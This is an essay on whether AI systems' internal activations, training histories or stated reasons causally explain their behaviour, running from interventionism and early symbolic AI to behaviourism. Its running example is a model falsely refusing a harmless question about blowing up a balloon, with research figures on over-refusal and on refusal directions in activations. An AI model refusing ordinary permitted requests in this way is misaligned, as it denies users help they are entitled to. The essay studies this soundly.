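# Whether internal mechanisms or outputs of AI systems yield causal explanations of their behaviour

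## What counts as a causal explanation of an AI system's behaviour

A causal explanation of a behaviour identifies something that, had it been different, would have made the behaviour different. Researchers have looked for such explanations of AI systems in the data and rewards that shaped the system, the calculations inside it, the beliefs or goals that people ascribe to it, and the reasons it gives in its own writing. They disagree about which of these can causally explain behaviour and what evidence would show it. Part of this disagreement is older than AI, since psychologists have long argued over whether inner states explain what people and animals do. AI changes the argument because an engineer can record every number a model computes, run the model again on the same input, and alter one of those numbers along the way, which no experimenter can do with a brain. But the recording alone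 does not explain why the model behaved as it did.

### Language models and their behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that take in text and calculate what text is likely to come next. The program splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, with each layer computing new numbers from those of the layer before. If a₀ is the input, then a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the output. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they vary with the input. The functions depend on a far larger set of numbers, the weights, which are the same for every input. Developers train the model on a large amount of text and then on example conversations, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. The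 model's training history is the data, rewards and updates used in this process.

Layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a well-studied case in which the input is ABABA and certain heads find an earlier A and pass on the token that followed it, which makes B the likely next token. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token it could produce. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation to get the next one.

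"Output" means the text that a run produces. "Behaviour" covers both a single output and a pattern across many, such as a tendency to refuse certain kinds of request. An "internal operation" is any calculation between input and output.

The example throughout is a language model's refusal to answer a harmless question. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to turn down dangerous requests. When they asked it how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it could not help with "anything that could potentially cause harm or damage". Researchers call this a false refusal or over-refusal, and it is common enough to have its own test sets. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives another example, "How to kill a python process", which is a routine question about stopping a program.

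### Why a complete record is not an explanation

A complete list of the model's activations during the balloon refusal, from the first token of the question to the last token of the apology, would be accurate but would not causally explain the refusal. It would include only the values that occurred, and a causal explanation also requires knowing what would have happened under other conditions. For example, we would need to know whether the model would have helped if the user had written "inflate", or if its training examples had contained fewer apologies.

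Millière and Buckner (2024) claim in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that even a complete mathematical description of a model, as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to settle questions about a model's behaviour by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token.

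The function, unlike the printout, can be run on an altered input to see what comes out, which is why experiments on models are possible. But having the function is not enough to determine which of the billions of possible alterations are worth trying, or which results belong together. An explanation has to select among them. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account of a complex causal system would be burdensome and counterproductive, and they look to causal abstraction, the theory that a simpler causal model can faithfully stand in for the full one.

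Philosophers disagree about how much detail a causal explanation can leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the main positions. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that a description of a mechanism is only a sketch if it omits relevant detail. His critics answer that omitting detail can leave an explanation no worse and sometimes makes it better. Michael Strevens holds that an explanation of why a window shattered should include only what made a difference to whether it shattered, and omit whatever affected only the way it broke. By that standard, an explanation of why the model refused at all can omit whatever affected only the exact wording of the apology.

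### Causes as things one could change

Identifying which details made a difference requires a view of what a cause is. Research on neural networks often uses interventionism, an account associated mainly with the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability.

The word "intervention" does a lot of work here, and a barometer shows why. A low reading goes with storms, because low air pressure produces both. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand has learned nothing about the weather. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm), where "do" marks a value that someone has set and not merely observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions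 that an intervention on X must meet if it is to test whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone sets the value of X and cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It affects Y, if at all, only by way of X. A drug trial breaks this condition when patients recover because they expect to.
- Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before moving the needle breaks this one.
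- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

A causal explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". This requirement excludes facts that are true but make no difference to the outcome. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. Explanations also differ in the range of conditions under which they hold. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring until the spring is stretched too far. An explanation of an AI system's refusals in terms of alarming words such as "blow up" might likewise hold for short questions and fail for long conversations, and it would still be a causal explanation of the refusals to short questions.

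Two objections to interventionism bear on AI. One is that the definition of an intervention already contains the word "cause", so the account cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. Woodward replies that it does not need to, because an experimenter can check the four conditions without knowing beforehand whether X causes Y. The other objection, from Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, seems harder to meet. If better explanations answer more what-if questions, then the most detailed description should always be the best explanation, and in a language model that description is the giant function that Millière and Buckner dismissed. Researchers can use interventionism to find which details matter to a behaviour, but it is less clear that they can use it to decide when to stop adding details.

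### Three rungs of evidence

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question of association, written P(y | x). "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question of intervention, written P(y | do(x)). "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question, about how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ happened.

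Evidence from a lower rung cannot settle a question on a higher one. Sales records alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. A controlled trial shows a drug's average effect, but it cannot show how a particular patient who took the drug would have fared without it, because nobody can rerun the same week.

Pearl was writing about what learning machines could infer. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to what researchers can infer about the machines, and also uses refusal as its worked example. The table adapts that example.

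| Rung | Question about refusal | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusing? | An outside observer can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here alter refusals on the prompts tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
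| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, would different activations have produced a different reply? | For this run, the change would have altered the reply | The same holds for other prompts |

The difference between association and intervention is the easiest to miss. A probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, can predict refusals very well even if the model doesn't use that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

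Joshi and colleagues think that rerunning a model on the same prompt with one number changed may not be enough to establish a counterfactual, even though such reruns make counterfactuals look easier to test in a model than in a patient. In Pearl's scheme, a counterfactual takes three steps: infer from the actual run whatever else made it turn out as it did, make the change, and calculate forward with everything inferred in the first step held fixed. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, carries out only the change. One could object that in a program with no randomness the input and the weights already fix everything else. That objection seems right for a question about a single raw number. It is weaker for a question such as whether the model would have refused without its representation of danger, because somebody has to decide which numbers make up that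 representation and which ones to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues list the conditions under which patching and a true counterfactual agree as an open research question.

They also checked how carefully the field words its results. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. This figure depends on how strongly they took verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to imply causation. They attribute the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than bad findings.

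### Four explanations of one refusal

Mentalism is the practice of explaining behaviour by inner states or processes, such as beliefs, goals or representations. The term is used mainly by critics of the practice, including behaviourist psychologists, who explain behaviour by environment and history instead.

A behaviourist would start with the wording of the balloon question and the model's training data. Kim and Kim tested such an explanation by intervening on the training data. They took 256 safety examples in which the reply contained a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") followed by a reason, and trained copies of the same model on different versions of those replies. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set when trained on both the refusal and the reason. When trained on the reason alone, it answered 71% and gave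 instructions for the balloon. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Moving the refusal from the start of the training replies to the end raised the 39% to 60%, so the effect depends partly on how a reply begins.

The prompt matters as well. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part from dangerous training requests, so that a request about burgling a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. In one setup, the trained model refused 71% of these cleaned-up requests. Refusals fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the requests further from the originals. The rewording also made the requests vaguer, so distance from the training examples may not be the only cause of the drop.

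Someone who prefers to look inside the model would point to a component. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over prompts it should refuse, and separately over harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction r in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of r to an activation x during a run, so that x becomes x + αr, makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the direction derived from safety refusals reduced false refusals almost to zero. On this view, the model declined the balloon question because its activations lay too far along such a direction. However, Joad and colleagues say that they do not use these interventions to establish causal mediation.

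A simpler, everyday explanation is that the model refused because it thought the request was dangerous and wanted to avoid doing harm. This mentalist explanation can be tested, although it may seem only to restate the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction in models' activations for harmfulness and a distinct one for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and refuse it anyway. If that happened with the balloon, the everyday explanation is wrong.

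Finally, the model gave the reason that the request could cause harm or damage, which fits the request badly. The model also gave this reason after the apology, and because a model produces its tokens in order, the words stating the reason cannot have caused the apology. They could still correctly report some state that preceded both, or they could equally be the kind of sentence that followed an apology in the training examples.

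These explanations can all be true at once. Training shaped the weights, and the weights turned the prompt into activations that favoured an apology. "It took the request for a dangerous one" might be a fair summary of those activations, and the stated reason might report them accurately. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished the etiological side of an explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from the constitutive side, which concerns the internal mechanisms at work. An account of the training data can supply the first, and an account of a component can supply the second.

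Defenders of historical and mechanistic explanations disagree about what each can do alone. Kim and Kim corrected much of the fault by deleting sentences from a data set, and someone who explains behaviour by its history can reasonably ask what examining the activations would have added. A mechanist can reply with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Whether that is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. The mechanism is more useful to someone who has to predict a trained model's reply to an unfamiliar prompt than to someone about to train a new model.

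Supporters of explaining a model's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals value a short description that covers many prompts and might fit models with quite different internal mechanisms. Critics ask for an experiment whose result can be predicted from the description but not from a list of activations. People also disagree about whether a model's stated reasons are any evidence of what caused its behaviour, or only more output that needs explaining.

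Anyone who looks inside the model still faces the problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence rules out rival explanations. Joad and colleagues derived eleven directions from eleven sets of prompts. Many of the directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way, so successful steering along one direction does not show that it caused the model to refuse the balloon question.

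## The mentalist assumptions of early AI research

Some of the founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to explain human thinking, and they expected the explanations to be computer programs. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon described a problem solver as a set of memories that hold symbols, simple operations on those symbols, and rules that combine the operations into a program. In their view, explaining a piece of behaviour means giving a program that generates it.

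American psychology had for decades largely confined itself to stimuli and responses, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner denied that inner states explained anything. Newell and colleagues placed many things between stimulus and response, including stored strategies and subproblems. Their mentalism was unusually exact because each of these was a definite item in a program, and anyone could run the program to find out what behaviour followed. They claimed that neurons and circuits can carry out the same information processes, but not that the two resemble each other.

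Newell and colleagues used the example of the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it add each theorem it proved to its memory. It proved 38, including Theorem 2.12, which took about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems available. When they left only the axioms in memory, the program failed to prove 2.12. When they added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. These interventions show that the program's success depended on what its memory held. Newell and colleagues expected people to respond to hints and ordering in the same way, but their experiments with human subjects were still under way.

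### A student and a program on the same problem

A closer comparison needs a record of the steps between question and answer. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud as they worked, and called the transcript a protocol. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, define protocol analysis as inferring a person's information processes from what the person says while solving a problem. The researchers also had the computer print a program's steps, producing a record called a trace.

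They used a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) for this. It has three kinds of goals: to transform one expression into another, to reduce a difference between two expressions, and to apply a rule to an expression. GPS compares the expression it has with the one it needs, selects a difference, and looks up which rules affect that kind of difference. If a rule does not fit the expression, making it fit becomes a new goal. This method is called means-ends analysis.

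In 1961 Newell and Simon published a comparison between GPS and a student working on one problem. The task was to turn (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) into ¬(¬Q ∧ P), using a fixed list of rules. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", although one can do the exercise as a mere rearrangement of marks. Three of the rules matter here:

- Rule 6 turns A → B into ¬A ∨ B.
- Rule 7 turns (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B ∧ C).
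- Rule 8 keeps one side of an "and" and discards the other.

| The student, thinking aloud | GPS, in its trace |
|---|---|
| Considers using rule 8 to drop one side, then decides against it because that would lose P or Q | Sets a goal of removing R, which is missing from the target. Tries rule 8 on each side in turn and rejects both results, since one lacks Q and the other lacks P |
| Wants to get rid of the arrows. Applies rule 6 to both sides, giving (¬R ∨ ¬P) ∧ (R ∨ Q), and hopes to use rule 7 | Sets a goal of applying rule 7, which needs "or" on both sides. Applies rule 6 to the left side and then the right, giving the same expression |
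| Sees that rule 7 almost fits, but that one R needs a "not" | Finds the same mismatch and sets a goal of changing the sign of R |
| Goes back, and remarks that rule 6 should have gone on the left side only | Applies rule 6 to the right side of the current expression, which brings the arrow back, and abandons this line |

The two records match in which rules are tried, in what order, and what goes wrong, but Newell and Simon also reported differences. The student dealt with both versions of rule 8 in one remark, while GPS needed two separate attempts. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have gone through both silently. They offered no such explanation for the last row, where the student went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in GPS corresponded to this.

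To treat this comparison as a causal explanation of what the student did, one has to assume that:

- inner goals and operations on symbols cause a person's behaviour;
- what people say as they work reveals those goals and operations;
- a program explains the behaviour if its trace matches the transcript.

A programmer can delete a rule from GPS's table, run the program again and watch the trace change, which isn't possible with the student. So for GPS itself, nobody needs to assume that the goals are causes.

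### Functionalism

In a series of papers in the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended the idea that a student and a computer can have the same goal even though they have no physical part in common. His view, which became known as functionalism, is that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a goal because of its causal role: what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour it helps to produce. Putnam's model was the machine table, which lists an output o and a next state s′ for each state s and input i. The table does not specify what the machine is made of. A person and an octopus might therefore both be in pain, although their brains are very different, and a person and a computer might both be trying to remove R from an expression.

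Researchers worked with a similar idea before Putnam. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) quotes the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who held in 1952 that computers could simulate certain functions of the brain but not its physical structure. The idea appeared even earlier in behaviourism. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) recounts that in 1929 the behaviourist Clark Hull and the chemist H. D. Baernstein described an electrical device that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex. They argued that learning and thought no more require living tissue than flight does. So one can hold that the material doesn't matter without explaining behaviour by inner goals.

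Functionalism allows the student and GPS to share a goal, but it gives no reason to think they do. Machines with different tables can give the same output for every input anyone has tried. Newell and Simon relied on the transcript to find out which table was the student's.

### Dreyfus on whether inner rules do any work

The best-known attack on this programme was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reproduced by RAND, Newell and Shaw's own institute. Dreyfus objected to the assumption that human thinking must proceed in discrete steps, as a digital computer does. A resistor network, for example, can find the shortest path through a maze of connections without trying one path after another, and the brain might work like that.

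Dreyfus developed the point in a 1972 book. Planets move according to differential equations, but they don't solve them. A chemical solution can reach equilibrium in moments when a computer would need centuries to calculate the result step by step, and nobody concludes that the solution is doing the same calculation faster. The fact that a set of rules correctly describes a process is therefore no evidence that the rules play any part in producing it. Dreyfus thought that the student in the logic experiment might have seen that the two sides of the expression were alike and dealt with rule 8 once for both, in which case the two silent attempts that Newell and Simon suggested never happened.

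Newell and colleagues' main defence of their approach was that nobody had a better idea. They knew the standard caution that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". But the only alternative they could specify in 1958 was exhaustive search, and their best version of it would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. Newell and Simon still made this argument much later, when they said that the principal evidence for their approach was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses".

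An argument of that kind fails once somebody produces a competitor. By 1965 Dreyfus could point to a program by the logician Hao Wang that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, without the rules of thumb that the Logic Theorist used to guide its search. Neural networks later provided a more general competitor. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) notes that the designer of such a network supplies examples of inputs and outputs, but no rules relating features of the task.

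The strongest form of Newell and Simon's position is the physical symbol system hypothesis. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain it, the hypothesis claims that a large enough symbol-manipulating system can be organised to show general intelligence, and that any system that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be one. Current language models are neural networks, and their abilities are hard to reconcile with the second claim unless analysis finds that they have learned to manipulate symbols internally.

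Dreyfus was wrong about some of what digital computers could do. He forecast that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would require an entirely different sort of computer, but language models have made such progress on digital ones. His objection to treating programs as explanations of human thought still holds, because a program can solve a problem and still be a wrong account of how a person solves it.

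### Whether people can report what moved them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) criticises the assumption about verbal reports. It reviews experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, people took a series of painful electric shocks while learning a task, and then agreed to do it again. Some were given a good reason for repeating it, while others were told only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if they had talked themselves into finding the shocks mild. But they did not report significantly less pain than the others. In most of the reviewed studies that measured both, behaviour or bodily responses changed but verbal reports did not.

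In the most famous example, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by finding the actual cause through introspection. Their explanations are correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

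Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson replied in 1980 with an account of which reports to trust. People can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud may slow them down but doesn't otherwise change what they do, if nobody asks them to justify themselves. Someone who has to say afterwards why they did something must reconstruct the reason, and may well guess. On this account, participants in the stocking experiment had to report something they had never attended to, and the result has little bearing on a student who talks while working.

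The two sides of this exchange hardly disagree about the logic problem, although *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats the exchange as typical of polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The student who says "I can't use that rule, because I'd lose the Q" gives a cause that meets both conditions. Nisbett and Wilson would predict that the remark is true, as would Ericsson, and they would differ only over how the student came to make it, which a transcript of someone doing logic can't settle.

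People can miss the real cause of how they solved a problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. After a while, Maier casually set one cord swinging. People often found the solution within a minute (tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum), but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint when asked how they had thought of it. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, since a person may never have attended to the moving cord. However, it also means that even a sincere verbal protocol can leave out the event that led to the solution.

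The dispute has moved little since. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the stocking case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

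Newell and colleagues claimed less than their critics supposed. In a footnote, they called it misleading to compare thinking aloud with introspection. They wrote that thinking aloud is behaviour just as much as circling an answer on a test is, and that what one can infer from it is a separate question. They added that the inference is easier for a machine, because a researcher can determine exactly how the printed record corresponds to the internal processes. This holds for a program whose programmers wrote the instructions for printing the record, but researchers have to test whether a language model's written reasoning corresponds to its internal processes.

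If a protocol is only behaviour, it is reasonable to require a theory of the student to reproduce it. But Dreyfus complained that whenever the program's trace contained a step the person had not mentioned, simulation researchers could suppose that the person had taken it unconsciously. He accepted this as a working hypothesis, but not as a finding.

### What a matching trace proves

Newell and Simon described GPS more cautiously in one 1961 paper than in another. In the first, they called it "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. In the second, they wrote that the program completely explained the subject's behaviour on the task "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus responded to the second claim by asking what we would think of Galileo if he had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

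The comparison seems too harsh, since few theories in psychology would pass it. Two of Dreyfus's other objections are stronger. The researchers had adjusted the program after the fact to bring it closer to the transcript, so the adjustments produced part of the agreement. They had also chosen tasks that people can describe as they do them, such as puzzles and games, and left out tasks such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence, where people can say little about how they do it.

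The Logic Theorist, by contrast, was not fitted to human data, yet it still showed some effects familiar from psychology. Given all the earlier theorems, it took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 because it explored so many dead ends. Given only the axioms and one useful theorem, it took about 15 minutes. People also do worse on a problem when earlier problems have led them to try the wrong approach, an effect psychologists call "set". The resemblance counts for more because nobody built it in, but it is still only a resemblance, and any program that searches in a fixed order might show it.

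Hull's device could match an animal's behaviour without showing which explanation of that behaviour was correct. Its push buttons stood for stimuli and its lamp for the response. After someone had pressed the "bell" button together with the "food" button, the bell button alone would light the lamp. A second button could come to light it too, and Pavlov's theory offered two explanations. Either the animal had learned the two stimuli as a group, or its learning about one had spread to others. Cordeschi points out that the second button would have lit the lamp even if nobody had included it in the training. The lamp coming on was therefore no evidence for one principle over the other, even though the builders could see all the wiring.

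### Program parts named GOAL

Some of the plausibility of these explanations may have come from the labels. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher McDermott (1976) warned his own field against "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the procedure something like G0034 instead, and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. He considered "General Problem Solver" another example, and thought "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement.

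A functionalist should welcome this test, since functionalism defines a state by its causal role rather than its name. GPS does fairly well on it. If its goals are renamed, it still has entries in memory that persist while the program works on something else, produce further entries, and lead to a different attempt when one fails. That is a good part of what a goal does in a person, but not all of it, since the student went back to revise a step and GPS could not.

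Labels can also mislead people about language models, but they are added later. Developers don't write a procedure called GOAL, but researchers later name directions in the model's activations, calling one "harmfulness" and another "refusal". Following McDermott, one can ask whether the experiments would convince anyone if the directions were called 17 and 18.

### Turing's test and the opposite reading

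Konigsberg's *Beyond Behavior* (2026) argues that AI has been behaviourist from the start, nearly the reverse of the mentalist account given so far. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Most commentators regard the game as a practical shortcut, but Konigsberg thinks it committed AI to the view that only behaviour counts as evidence and the process behind it is irrelevant. In this account, later tests inherited this view, until researchers were crediting systems with "reasoning" on the basis of benchmark scores alone. The standard objection to such tests, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that a big enough lookup table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would pass any of them without reasoning.

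Early AI researchers often judged machines by their behaviour. Cordeschi finds that Oettinger was already using Turing's game in 1952 to test programs with narrow skills. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, defined the aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Even Newell and colleagues listed the Logic Theorist's success in finding proofs as their first reason for thinking it resembled a human problem solver.

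But Konigsberg's account doesn't fit the work on protocols. Someone who believed that only outputs mattered would have had no use for a transcript of a student's false starts. A footnote in *Beyond Behavior* also places Newell and Simon at the 1956 symposium often taken as the start of the cognitive revolution, which brought inner processes back into psychology.

The two readings mostly describe different people, or the same people with different aims. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "Simulation versus Engineering Analysis" among the disputes that had divided the field since 1955 and were still open. Newell was on the simulation side. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), he worked on modelling the human mind by computer from the autumn of 1955 onward. Cordeschi similarly holds that assumptions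 about representation and functional equivalence matter to AI as a science of mind, but that almost none of them matter to AI as engineering.

Whether Wang's program improved on the Logic Theorist depends on the aim. It was plainly better at proving theorems, with 52 proofs to 38, but it was not a candidate explanation of how people do logic. An engineer could prefer it without holding any view about minds. Engineers did use mental words, but they could use them loosely. Maurice Wilkes, who led the group that built one of the first stored-program computers, warned in 1953 that using "think" for a program's branching instructions was justified only if the word served as a convenient technical term.

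Konigsberg therefore seems right about how engineers have judged their systems, but wrong if the claim covers all of early AI. The complaint is still serious, because most later work took the engineering side. Two systems can give the same answers on a test and different answers outside it. A lookup table and a system that reasons, for example, would differ on the first question missing from the table. Even engineers with no interest in human psychology need to know which of the two they have built.

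## Explaining behaviour by environment and training history

If two systems give the same answers on a test, a behaviourist would look for the difference between them in their training and the conditions they operate in. B. F. Skinner took this approach to people and animals, and a few researchers now apply it to machines. It suits machines better in one respect because, although nobody can raise the same child twice, a developer can train two copies of a model on data that differ in only one way, as Kim and Kim did with refusals, and compare what the copies do.

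### The charges against inner states

In his best-known experiments, Skinner put a rat in a box with a bar. If pressing the bar releases food, the rat presses it more often, and the food is called a reinforcer. If the bar works only while a light is on, the rat learns to press it only then, and the light is called a discriminative stimulus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Skinner thought that even speech results from shaping by consequences like these.

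Everyday explanations of behaviour usually name something inside the person, such as a belief or a character trait. Skinner thought many of these explanations were circular. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It — Part 2* (Moore, 2013) quotes a passage in which he describes how people see a fluid flowing slowly, call it viscous, and then say it flows slowly because it is viscous. Similarly, when someone who has slipped before walks carefully on a slippery floor, observers attribute this to caution. People can reason the same way about a language model. If it refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, they may call it over-cautious and then say it refused because it is over-cautious, although the refusal was their only evidence.

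Skinner also objected that an inner state needs a cause of its own. Silent thinking, for example, is "simply more behavior to be explained". When psychologists compare the mind to a computer program, Moore asks who wrote the code. Newell and his colleagues wrote it for the General Problem Solver, and a language model's equivalent comes mostly from training.

The most practical objection to explaining behaviour by inner states is that it distracts people from the things they could change. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It — Part 1* (Moore, 2013) quotes Skinner's definition of an explanation as "the demonstration of a functional relationship between behavior and manipulable or controllable variables". This is close to the interventionist account of causes, but Skinner looked for those variables in the environment and the individual's history, while an interventionist accepts any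 variable that affects behaviour when someone changes it.

Explaining a refusal by "caution" is circular when the refusal is the only evidence of caution, but not when someone can measure the inner state separately. Skinner accepted this for fluids, and called a molecular explanation of viscosity a step forward. An inner state also needs a cause of its own, but that doesn't rule it out as an explanation, because every event in the environment needs one too.

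Moore's toothache example shows where the two accounts of causation differ. Most people would say they take a painkiller because the tooth hurts. Moore says the infection causes both the pain and the pill-taking, in which case the pain would predict the pill-taking without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. This seems wrong on the interventionist test. If a dentist numbs the tooth but leaves the infection, the patient has no reason to take a painkiller, so changing the pain changes the behaviour.

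The charge of distraction is harder to dismiss, because people seem to like inner explanations for the wrong reasons. Moore cites experiments by Weisberg and colleagues in which readers found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying with added information about the brain, even when that information was logically irrelevant. A diagram of a network's components could plausibly have the same effect on people who want to know why a model refused a request.

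### Private events and public activations

Critics often take behaviourists to claim that science may deal only with what several people can observe, a view called methodological behaviourism. Its supporters either leave mental states out of their explanations or define them by observable measurements.

Skinner's radical behaviourism allows discussion of thoughts because it treats them as behaviour. On this view, a chess player who silently tries out moves is behaving on a scale too small for anyone else to notice, and the same laws are supposed to govern silent and open moves. Skinner objected to giving thoughts a special causal role. In a passage that Moore quotes, he allows that a private event may be one link in a series of causes, but adds that it seldom is.

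The difference matters for AI because a model's activations aren't private. Anyone with the weights can record them, and someone else can check the recording, so methodological behaviourists have no reason to exclude activations. Radical behaviourists do, since Moore counts brain activity as part of the response that needs explaining and would presumably say the same about activations.

### Behaviour analysis for machines

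Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior Analysis*, proposes a branch of behaviour analysis that studies machines. Lanovaz cites as one reason the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist messages and support for genocide. Its engineers knew the code but had not foreseen this. Lanovaz thinks that studying Tay's responses to different inputs beforehand might have prevented the posts.

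The proposed analysis has three parts. The antecedent is the input from the environment, such as a typed question. The behaviour is an output that affects a user. The consequence is a change in the environment that follows the output, provided the machine can detect the change and its later responses depend on it. Lanovaz leaves the study of everything between input and output to engineers, much as psychologists leave the study of the brain to physiologists.

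To show how this might work, Lanovaz imagines a chatbot that receives sound and video. In phase A, an experimenter says a made-up word at set times and keeps a neutral face. In phase B, the experimenter says the same word but smiles whenever the chatbot responds within two seconds, for example by saying "hi". In a reversal design, the experimenter then returns to phase A. If the chatbot responds more often in phase B and less often when the smiles stop, the smiles are controlling its behaviour. Lanovaz reports no results, and the plan assumes that the chatbot's makers have programmed smiles to act as a reinforcer.

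The plan would need adapting for most language models because their weights stay fixed during a conversation. A smile, or a written equivalent, could affect later replies only by becoming part of the text the model processes.

The comparison with conditioning can go further than Lanovaz takes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the training of neural networks to operant shaping, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. On a fuller version of the comparison:

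- the prompt is a set of discriminative stimuli;
- the output is open behaviour, and the layers before it are covert behaviour;
- each token becomes a stimulus for the next, so that a reply is a chain of responses;
- gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, plays the part of the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's principle that satisfying results strengthen the responses that led to them.

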